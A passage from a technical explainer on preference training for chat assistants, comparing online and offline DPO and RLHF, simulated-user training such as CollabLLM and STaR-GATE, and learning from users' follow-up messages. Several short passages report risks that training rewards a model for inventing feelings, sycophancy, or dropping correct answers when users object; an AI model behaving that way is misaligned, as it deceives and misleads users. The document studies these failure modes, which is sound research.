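The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A policy that writes the message 10 percent of the time and the recipe the other 90 percent therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the message. The KL penalty in RLHF would rule out the recipe, because it becomes infinite for a reply the reference model never gives.

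Real models rarely give any reply a probability of exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem can occur. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight replies, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised one reply's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that reply was missing from the data. With a refreshed generator, a reply like the recipe would soon appear in the training data. If the reward model gave it a low score, the next update would make it less likely.

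Xu and colleagues compared fixed and fresh training replies on a safety dataset. After one round of DPO on the published pairs, the model's replies were safe 71.8 percent of the time. When they had the latest model write new replies, scored these with a reward model and repeated the process, the rate reached 86.7 percent after one round, 99.7 percent after two and 99.9 percent after four. PPO reached 99.6 percent, and its replies were much more helpful. On Anthropic's comparison data, GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO by 42 percent to 30, with the rest ties, and to the repeated version by a smaller margin, 36 percent to 28.

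Online training also produces a wider range of replies, but this does not seem enough to explain its advantage. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it, and trained another model on it offline. Both models had the same data, but on three of four datasets the second did little better than a model trained on the original offline pairs. Training on the saved data in its original order would reproduce the online run, so the difference comes from when the model sees each reply. A reply seems to be most useful when the model is likely to write it at the time.

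Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Meta's finding that a generator can be several updates out of date. Shuffled data nearly matched online training on only one of the four datasets, a set of comparisons from Arena, so timing may matter less for some kinds of chat. Most of the models in the study had only 770 million parameters, but a smaller gap between shuffled and online training remained in models of up to 11 billion.

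Training on better replies did not solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written by a finished online policy, it barely improved. Pairs that included a reply from the starting model worked better. Similarly, in *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own replies, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from another model's replies. However, Geng and colleagues had large gains on AlpacaEval with pairs written entirely by other models.

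### Judging is easier than writing

Tang and colleagues found that a model can get better at judging replies without getting equally good at writing them. They used each model's probabilities to predict which of two recorded replies was better. Models trained offline were right 60 to 70 percent of the time and models trained online about half the time or less, yet the online models wrote better replies. Offline training rewards a model for raising the probability of the better recorded reply relative to the worse one, which it can do without making the better reply more likely.

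Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the advantage of online training is odd, because the reward model in ordinary RLHF learns from the same human comparisons that DPO would use. Its scores for new replies therefore cannot add any information about what people want. They proved that under ideal conditions, including reward models and policies that can represent the same preferences, online and offline training lead to the same policy.

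In practice, online training did better than offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points on summaries of Reddit posts, even though Swamy and colleagues used the same human data and the same DPO loss for both. They argue that a good judge is easier to train than a good writer, since recognising a suitable card message, for example, is easier than choosing every word of one. A limited number of comparisons can therefore produce a fairly good judge, which can then guide the search for good replies.

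They tested this by making writing about as easy as judging. With two-word summaries, the benefit of online training shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when the reward measured how closely a summary's wording matched a human-written one, since a judge that has learned the right wording could also generate it. Giving the online method nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that online training works just by supplying more data.

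The objection about information is weaker for Meta's experiment. Athene scored the replies in every run, but in the online runs it also scored new replies that the offline generator would have been unlikely to produce. Those scores supplied new information about how Athene rates replies.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a case closer to this one, in which a perfect judge labels every new batch. They show that, apart from constant factors, the number of comparisons needed to bring the policy's error down to $\varepsilon$ is

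$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{online}} \sim C \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is larger when the starting policy rarely produces replies like those the best policy would give. The offline formula describes the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many comparisons offline but only twice as many online. Each online update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next replies are more informative. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, and a real reward model has biases. If the reward model overrates long replies, fresh sampling will also find long replies more efficiently.

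Swamy and colleagues doubt another common explanation, that online training teaches a model to recover from a mistake. A language model normally cannot delete a word it has written. It can recover in its next turn, for example by noticing that the user wanted a card message and apologising for writing a speech, but Meta's training ended with the first reply.

### Fresh replies without fresh human judgements

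During Meta's chat training, the reward model Athene scored every reply instead of people, and the researchers did not update it. The experiment therefore supports sampling from the current model, but not the idea that people must keep labelling those samples. Anthropic's weekly rounds had combined new samples with new human labels.

With 1,500 updates of 32 pairs each, a full run used up to 48,000 pairs. At the prices Lambert gives, having people compare each pair once would cost from $48,000 to more than $480,000. In the run that refreshed its samples every 10 updates, people would also have to judge 320 pairs before each refresh. At Anthropic's pace of one round a week, the run's 150 refreshes would take almost three years.

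The experiment did not include a run with new human labels, so it does not rule out that they would have helped. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's replies move away from those the reward model was trained on. Tang and colleagues saw this happen, and both their online and offline policies eventually got worse as training continued. A developer who trains for longer, or who wants to teach a norm that the reward model handles badly, may still need people to check and update the reward model. That might take far fewer labels than having people judge every pair.

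### Beyond the first reply

All of Meta's chat prompts were opening messages, and the training rewarded a single reply to each. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an assistant should behave later in a conversation, for example after the user has changed their mind. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage in conversations with several turns, because the need to plan makes writing replies harder relative to judging them, but they did not test this.

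The experiment also used only one starting model. Bhaskar and colleagues provide some reassurance, since they found that training on fresh replies improved chat scores for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, GRPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.6 after SFT to 41.6. When the model reasoned before replying, the corresponding scores were 33.7 and 50.5. But the researchers did not compare this with offline training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using fresh replies.

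Model judges supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The training and test judges were different models, which makes it less likely that the gain reflects one judge's quirks, but they could all be biased towards complete, confident answers. Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure whether their models asked for clarification, acknowledged what users meant or repaired misunderstandings.

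Fresh sampling could make these habits worse. Suppose the reward model always scores a speech above the question "Is this for a card?" An offline dataset may contain that question once or not at all. An online generator could produce several versions of it, and each would score below the speech and become less likely. If the reward model valued the question correctly, the same process would make it more common. So the more efficiently training follows a reward model, the more it matters whether that model gives useful questions high scores.

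### Reasons to stay offline

Offline training is simpler to run than online training, which needs a generator, a reward model and the model in training to work together, with new weights passing between them. With offline training, a developer can generate and score all the replies once, then train without the generator or the reward model. Semi-online training falls in between, because the generator can write all the replies for the next few updates in parallel. The time saved depends on the software.

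These savings matter most when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training an agent to carry out research tasks. Its developers considered online reinforcement learning too expensive, so they had the model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and removed any pair whose scores were not clearly in the right order. This left about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) also treats the choice as a trade-off between online data's better coverage and the computing needed to collect it.

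Some of the weakness of offline DPO may come from the loss. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and a broad family of similar losses cannot improve a model on prompts it handles badly without making it worse on prompts it handles perfectly. They argue that offline methods are still worth developing, and their alternative had higher win rates than DPO. But a better loss may not remove the need for fresh replies. Meta used the same loss for its offline and online DPO runs, and Tang and colleagues still found a gap between offline and online training on most datasets when the loss only trained the model to copy the better reply.

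Developers can inspect a fixed dataset before it affects the model, which is the strongest practical argument for using one. In a fully online run, each pair affects the model almost as soon as it is generated. In their safety experiment, Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both replies were unsafe, which raised the share of safe replies after DPO from 71.8 to 80.8 percent and made the replies more helpful. Removing pairs in which both replies were safe raised the share further, to 95.8 percent, but made the replies much less helpful. Inspection has limits, as Olmo 3's pairs showed by looking harmless despite containing hidden sycophancy.

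Training in a few large rounds could preserve much of this control, because a developer could read and filter each batch before training on it, then have the updated model write the next. Xu and colleagues matched PPO's level of safety after two rounds, and Kim and colleagues designed a way of choosing replies that also needs only two rounds in their simplified setting.

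## CollabLLM: training with simulated users

In Meta's chat training, each episode ended with the model's first reply, as is usual in RLHF for chat. This favours answering at once over asking a clarifying question such as "Is this for a card or a speech?", because the benefit of asking comes only two turns later.

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech (2025) score a reply only after letting the conversation continue. A second language model plays the user, so people don't have to take part in thousands of practice conversations. Unlike the people in the imagined conversations used for offline reinforcement learning, this simulated user responds to what the assistant has just written.

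### Scoring a reply by what follows it

GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given a goal, such as getting a particular article written. Only the simulated user can see the finished article. It is instructed to be vague at first, put in little effort, make occasional mistakes and end the chat once the goal is met.

To score a possible reply $y$ to a conversation $x$, the researchers have the assistant and the simulated user continue from that reply several times. They score each conversation as a whole and take the average, which they call the multiturn-aware reward:

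$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(x, y, f \mid g)\big] \approx \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} R(x, y, f_i \mid g)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal and each $f$ is one simulated continuation. Wu and colleagues used three continuations of at most two further turns, where a turn is a message from the user and a reply. The score for a whole conversation has three parts:

$$R = S - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + J$$

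$S$ measures how well the final result meets the goal, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalises the number of tokens $n$ that the user has to read and write. For coding and maths, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so the penalty reached its limit of 1 at 2,000 tokens. $J$ is a model judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the assistant was.

In the wedding example, the user wants a few words for a card. The table gives invented scores for three ways the conversation could continue after a direct answer and three ways it could continue after a clarifying question.

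| First reply | What happens next | $S$ | Tokens | $J$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The user explains about the card and gets a message | 0.8 | 700 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Speech | The user asks for something shorter and gets a short speech | 0.2 | 900 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Speech | The user asks for something shorter, then explains about the card | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Question | The user says "card" and gets a message | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.55 |
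| Question | The user says "card", then asks for more warmth | 0.9 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Question | The user says "just a few words" and gets a toast | 0.3 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The speech averages 0.50 and the question 1.37, so training makes the question more likely. Without the judge's engagement score, the question would still average more, 0.60 to 0.17, because it leads to a better result with less reading.

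Wu and colleagues show the same reversal in a real example. A simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user had not requested, while the other first asked about preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero when checked only for whether they solved the task immediately. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions, especially when the simulation ran for two or three further turns.

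### From rewards to training data

The researchers used these rewards to build a fixed dataset before any online training. GPT-4o wrote several replies at each point in a conversation, and the multiturn-aware reward ranked them. The best reply became an SFT example and the chosen reply in a DPO pair, and a lower-ranked reply became the rejected one. The conversation then continued from the best reply, and the process repeated. This produced 500 training conversations of about five turns each for each of three tasks.

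The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this data with SFT or offline DPO. For the online versions, they trained the SFT model further with PPO and the offline DPO model with online DPO. In both, the model being trained generated its own replies and took part in the simulations.

The three tasks were writing a document, solving a coding problem and solving a hard maths problem, each in conversation with a simulated user. For documents, the researchers used BLEU, a standard score, to measure how much the wording overlapped with the target article. The "prompted" model in the table is the original Llama with instructions to ask clarifying questions.

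| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passed (%) | Maths correct (%) | Interactivity on documents (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted Llama | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance over the prompted model by an average of 18.5 percent in relative terms. The absolute gains were 1.8, 2 and 4 points. With 600 coding problems and 200 maths problems, the gain on either could be due to chance. Length fell more consistently, with 8 to 18 percent fewer tokens per conversation on all three tasks. The large gain in interactivity is less impressive than it looks, because the training reward included a judge's score for engagement. For the interactivity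 test, the judge was instructed to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

### Writing with real people

The researchers then had 201 people on Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama, the prompted version or CollabLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, without knowing which one it was, and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

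CollabLLM's documents averaged a rating of 8.50, and 56.9 percent of its users rated their document very good, compared with 39.3 percent for the original model. Wu and colleagues report a 17.6 percent rise in user satisfaction. People finished 10.4 percent sooner than with the original model and 15.6 percent sooner than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, ratings of the original model fell while CollabLLM's rose. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A CollabLLM user had to repeat information they had already given, so the model could still forget answers to its own questions.

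The time saved is good evidence that the questions were worth the extra turns in this task. It is less clear that CollabLLM learned when a question is needed. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on coding and tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions and 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 16 and 10 percent for the original Llama and 15 and 4 percent for GPT-4o. At least outside the task it had learned, training made the model ask much more often without making it much more selective. CollabLLM was 1.9 times as likely to ask when a question was ambiguous as when it was clear, compared with 1.7 times for the original model and 3.5 times for GPT-4o.

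### STaR-GATE: keeping the most useful questions

An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), dealt only with what questions the assistant should ask. It gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model everyday requests, such as for a book recommendation. A larger model, Mixtral, played users with detailed personal backgrounds that the assistant could not see. GPT-4, which could see the backgrounds, wrote an ideal reply for each combination of user and request, 25,500 in all.

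For each training combination, the assistant held ten conversations of up to three questions with the simulated user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable under the original model:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\; \log p_{\mathrm{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

Here $t$ is the request, $s$ a conversation and $g$ the ideal reply. One set of questions is more useful than another if its answers make the original model more likely to write a suitable card message. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the highest-scoring questions and used the improved model to generate the next round of conversations.

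After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies over those of the original model 72 percent of the time. When other models simulated the user, the best rates were 65 and 62 percent, so some of the gain depended on which model simulated the user in training.

The model also had to learn to use the answers it got. When Andukuri and colleagues trained it only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training it on GPT-4's ideal replies taught it to invent details about the user, because those replies contained facts that had never come up in the conversation. Training worked best on final replies the model had written itself after the winning conversations. When the original model wrote the final reply from the trained model's conversations, its win rate was only 57 percent at best, so much of the improvement came from using the user's answers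 well. The method didn't teach the model whether to ask at all, because each conversation contained a randomly chosen number of questions.

### Preference Tree Optimization: branching a counselling session

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) applied a search like CollabLLM's to motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. At each turn, Llama 2 7B wrote several possible replies to a simulated patient who smoked or was obese. The researchers continued the conversation from each reply for five more messages, and a judge scored every branch. The replies that led to the best and worst branches formed a DPO pair if the branches' scores differed by at least 0.1. The session then continued from the best reply. After each round of training, the improved model generated the next set of pairs.

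With 96 simulated patients, the average score rose from 3.45 to 3.98 after seven rounds. The best model trained without looking ahead reached 3.78, so most of the gain came from choosing between immediate replies. Looking ahead made a statistically significant difference only to working alliance, a measure of the relationship between therapist and patient. The test is therefore weak evidence for planning over several turns.

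GPT-3.5 played every patient and judged every session, in both training and the final test. Some items on its questionnaire, such as "The therapist shared its feelings with me," also reward dishonesty from a machine. A model can score well on that item by inventing feelings, which breaks the maxim of quality.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

The main objection to all three methods is that the assistant may learn to please a simulated user who behaves unlike a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this difference in airline and retail customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 problems to the same AI agent.

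When GPT-4o played a customer, 49 percent of its turns were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. Simulators also gave more information without being asked. A typical simulated customer might start with a full name, email address and order number, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

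These differences made the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations, and it scored the agent higher than people did on naturalness and on being worth using again. A reward based on such ratings would treat an assistant as if it were already doing well.

The people in this study were acting out written instructions, and customers with real money at stake may be even less patient. But in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) also found a large gap when they compared simulators with real users from WildChat conversations. They grouped the users' behaviour into 500 types and checked how often 24 simulators showed each type when given the same goals. On their measure, 0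 means identical distributions. Two sets of real users differed by about 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, differed from real users by 0.25 and 0.47. The gap is wider on writing, which is also the task used in CollabLLM's human study. Combining simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using either alone.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite one simulator's instructions, some of its behaviours became more realistic, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

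### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

An unrealistic simulator could still teach useful habits. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators, keeping the training method and judges the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user, much like CollabLLM's. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

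In the main test, 283 people held writing conversations of at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3 percent of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

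When the role-play-trained assistant talked with the simulator used to train it, judges' scores for its conversations rose from 68.5 before training to 88.5 out of 100 after. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would miss this weakness.

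Adding real opening messages and a variety of personalities to the role-playing simulator helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator. Using larger models for role-playing brought no clear gain. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, probably because the larger model imitated real users more closely.

The null result for role-playing seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success with real people, and there are two likely explanations. First, CollabLLM's initial training data contained replies by GPT-4o, so its model may have improved partly by copying a stronger one, whereas Suh and colleagues trained their assistant on its own replies. Second, Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, which puts clarifying questions at the same disadvantage as in ordinary RLHF. Wu and colleagues' participants rated the conversation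 as it went along and the document at the end, so they had time to see whether a question had helped.

It is also uncertain how much the choice of simulator matters. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Google with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. They used WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each reply. The untrained assistant met 28.8 percent of the requirements, compared with about 40 percent after training with a role-playing simulator and about 41 percent after training with simulators fine-tuned on real conversations. On the same test, Suh and colleagues had found an 8-point gap between their basic role-playing simulator and their fine-tuned one.

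A role-playing simulator may be good enough if it only has to answer questions truthfully. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed a detail only when asked. The reward was the share of removed details that the assistant included in its final description, so it did not depend on a judge's opinion of the assistant's manner.

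An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that could ask one question for each missing detail recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent afterwards. Training made no real difference when the model could not ask anything, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. In 456 sessions with 76 human participants, the trained assistant also produced images that matched the target photograph more closely than the untrained assistant's did, while asking fewer questions and taking less time.

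Those participants could see the picture they wanted, whereas someone writing a wedding card may not know what they want until they see a draft. The assistant also kept asking until the participant stopped it or it reached 15 questions, so the human study did not test whether it would stop at the right time. In simulations where the assistant could choose when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

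### The cost of simulated conversations

None of these methods requires people to label replies, but they use far more generated text than single-reply training. CollabLLM scores each reply by simulating three continuations of up to two turns, which can add 12 messages and three judgements. A DPO pair requires at least two candidate replies, so it can take 24 messages. The three offline datasets covered 7,457 turns in total, so building them with two candidates per turn would have taken up to 179,000 simulated messages. Sampling more candidates would have raised that maximum.

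Having people play the user would have cost much more. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation in their user study. With two candidates per turn and three continuations of each, there are about 44,700 continuations. Continuations are shorter than full conversations, but even at $2.50 each, the total would have been about $112,000.

The judge can use more computing power than the rest of the training. Naous and colleagues estimated that a training run with a separate 14-billion-parameter judge took $5.48 \times 10^{19}$ calculations, or about 0.63 petaflop/s-days. They cut this to 0.28 by having the simulated user rate each reply before responding to it. The assistant did equally well on WildBench. The simulator's ratings are still a rough substitute for a person's. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings,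 out of a maximum of 1.

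## Learning from what users say next

Deployed assistants already talk to real people, so developers may not need to simulate them. A user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. If someone asks for a yes or a no, gets a whole sentence and types "I said YES or NO only", developers don't have to pay a labeller to find the fault. The complaint is also more specific than a preference pair, and it comes from the person who knows what the request meant.

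### How often users give feedback

Most research on this idea uses *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which released about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations.

How much feedback these conversations contain depends on what counts as feedback, but two studies both found that praise is rare. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17 percent were negative about the previous reply, 1 percent positive and 82 percent neither. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, counted messages in which users tried a request again with a correction or an added detail. These made up 26.5 percent of all user messages, or about 36 percent of follow-ups, and 83 percent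 of messages after the fifth turn.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned users' complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. About 13 percent of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to match. Each pair ranked the new reply above the one that had drawn the complaint. In another version, the model in training wrote both replies and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. The full dataset has 20,281 examples.

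Training on these pairs raised Qwen 2's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7 percent to 42.6 percent when Qwen 2 wrote the replies, and to 39.4 percent when GPT-4 wrote them. Pairs built from UltraFeedback's prompts, with GPT-4 choosing the better reply, gave 38.3 and 40.6 percent respectively. Real complaints were about as useful as a model judge's preferences on this test, but the method still needed GPT-4 at several steps.

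### Rereading a reply in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does not use the stronger model, the pairs or the reward model. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), relies on a chat model's usual ability to correct itself after the user complains. SDPO trains the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had seen the complaint.

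Each training example has three parts: the conversation so far $x$, the reply $y$, and the user's next message $o$. The model scores the reply twice. The first time it sees only the conversation. The second time its prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide. The score for token $y_i$ is the change in its log-probability:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

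Training then uses these scores as on-policy distillation does, except that the teacher is the model itself after reading one more message.

In the researchers' example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.4, but gives it 0.04 when the objection is added to its context. The comma's score is about −2.3, so training makes the model more likely to stop after one word. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.66, its score is about 0.1. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct answer.

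A follow-up on a new subject has little effect. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4, the scores for the email were close to zero. When the user instead followed up by asking for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative scores.

### Results on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the WildFeedback conversations. About 6,000 of the 20,000 had no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations with around 50,000 examples. The table gives scores before and after training.

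| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (Arena-Hard v2) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
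| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B's score on hard maths and coding was the only one to fall by more than 0.1 points. The same model gained by far the most on AlpacaEval. The other AlpacaEval gains, of 1 to 3 points on 805 questions, could be due to chance, but nearly all the changes are in the same direction, which is encouraging. The researchers suggest that smaller models make less reliable use of the follow-up, which would explain the decline but not the large gain. One possible reason for the gain is that they chose the learning rate by testing several on Qwen3-4B and then used it for all four models.

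Filtering the conversations helped, but the method did not depend on it. Trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval, while its score on hard maths and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged replies, so the four models were learning from other models' mistakes. The gains are more surprising for that reason, since Tang and colleagues had found that a model learns most from replies it is likely to write itself. The gains did not come from copying good replies, because ordinary SFT on the same replies lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and improved only creative writing. A company that trained on its own assistant's conversations would have on-policy data and might see larger gains, but the experiment with real users did not test this.

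The researchers used simulated users to test training on the model's own replies. One user liked short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. Qwen3-8B played the user and judged the results. It rated the trained Qwen3-4B better than the original more than 85 percent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 percent of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. The simulated user's messages commented only on style, while real users are less consistent and mix comments on style with everything else.

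### What the hindsight score rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that SDPO implicitly maximises the value of a reply to the user. They assume that people favour follow-ups that bring them more reward and that the model takes account of a follow-up as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The score for a whole reply, averaged over possible follow-ups, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

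where $r(x,y)$ is the reply's value to the user. In the derivation of DPO, the corresponding $Z$ depended only on the conversation and cancelled out. Here it depends on the reply as well, so it can cancel part of the value. If one reply is worth 1 more than another whatever the user says next, both terms on the right rise by 1 and the score stays the same. Even under these ideal assumptions, the average score measures how far a reply changes what the user is likely to say, which is only loosely related to how much the user liked it.

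A more practical problem is that training could discourage useful clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant asks whether the wedding message is for a card or a speech, and the user says "a card". Given that answer, the question is no longer needed, so the model will probably assign it a lower probability than before, and training would then make the model less likely to ask it. The researchers did not test for this. Developers might avoid the problem by leaving out follow-ups that answer a question, or by adding a principle about questions to the hindsight prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using principles in that prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

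The method could also teach a model to abandon correct answers when users object. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer and the model would back down, the model assigns that answer a lower probability after seeing the objection, and training then makes the model less likely to give it. Blank and colleagues had found that the DPO version of Olmo 3 7B, one of the four models trained here, backs down in this way, but none of the benchmarks in the table tests for it.

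### Meta's rewrites and personal rewards

Jin and colleagues at Meta call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Its two forms both start from a short profile of each user's tastes, which a language model writes from that user's past conversations.

In the first form, the model uses a user's complaint to rewrite the reply that drew it. The rewrite and the original become the chosen and rejected replies in a DPO pair. The second form also works for requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and the reward model Athene scores them with the user's profile in its prompt. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies then form a pair for online DPO. A user who often asks for statistics should get more of them as a result.

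The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat users' messages. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its replies with new ones written by Llama. Some of the users' complaints must therefore refer to faults in ChatGPT's replies that Llama's replies don't have.

For the main test, OpenAI's o3 read the history of each of 100 users, then compared the trained model's replies in later conversations with ChatGPT's original replies. The first three result columns below show how often o3 preferred the trained model, which did not see the profile in this version of the test. The last column shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

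| Training | Suits the user (%) | Follows the request (%) | Overall (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without the user's profile | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards with the user's profile | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

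Both forms easily beat the untrained model, and ten human participants also preferred them to it 72.6 and 74.0 percent of the time. But what users had said accounted for less than half of the improvement. Rewriting without the complaint raised the overall score by about 14 points, and including the complaint added 6 more. The profile added about 3 points overall and 8 on how well responses suited the user. On AlpacaEval, which has no particular user, rewards without a profile account for nearly all of the rise from 20.9 to 77.9. That fits the large gains from online DPO in Meta's experiment on fixed and fresh samples, which also used Athene.

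The complaints helped little without filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model Athene scored below the original, and used reward scores to remove low-quality examples. Training on rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard tests with this filtering, and by 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Developers usually train such reward models on preference pairs, so RLHI still relies on existing comparisons, though it reduces the need for new ones.

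The variety of users mattered too. Training on 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from 10.

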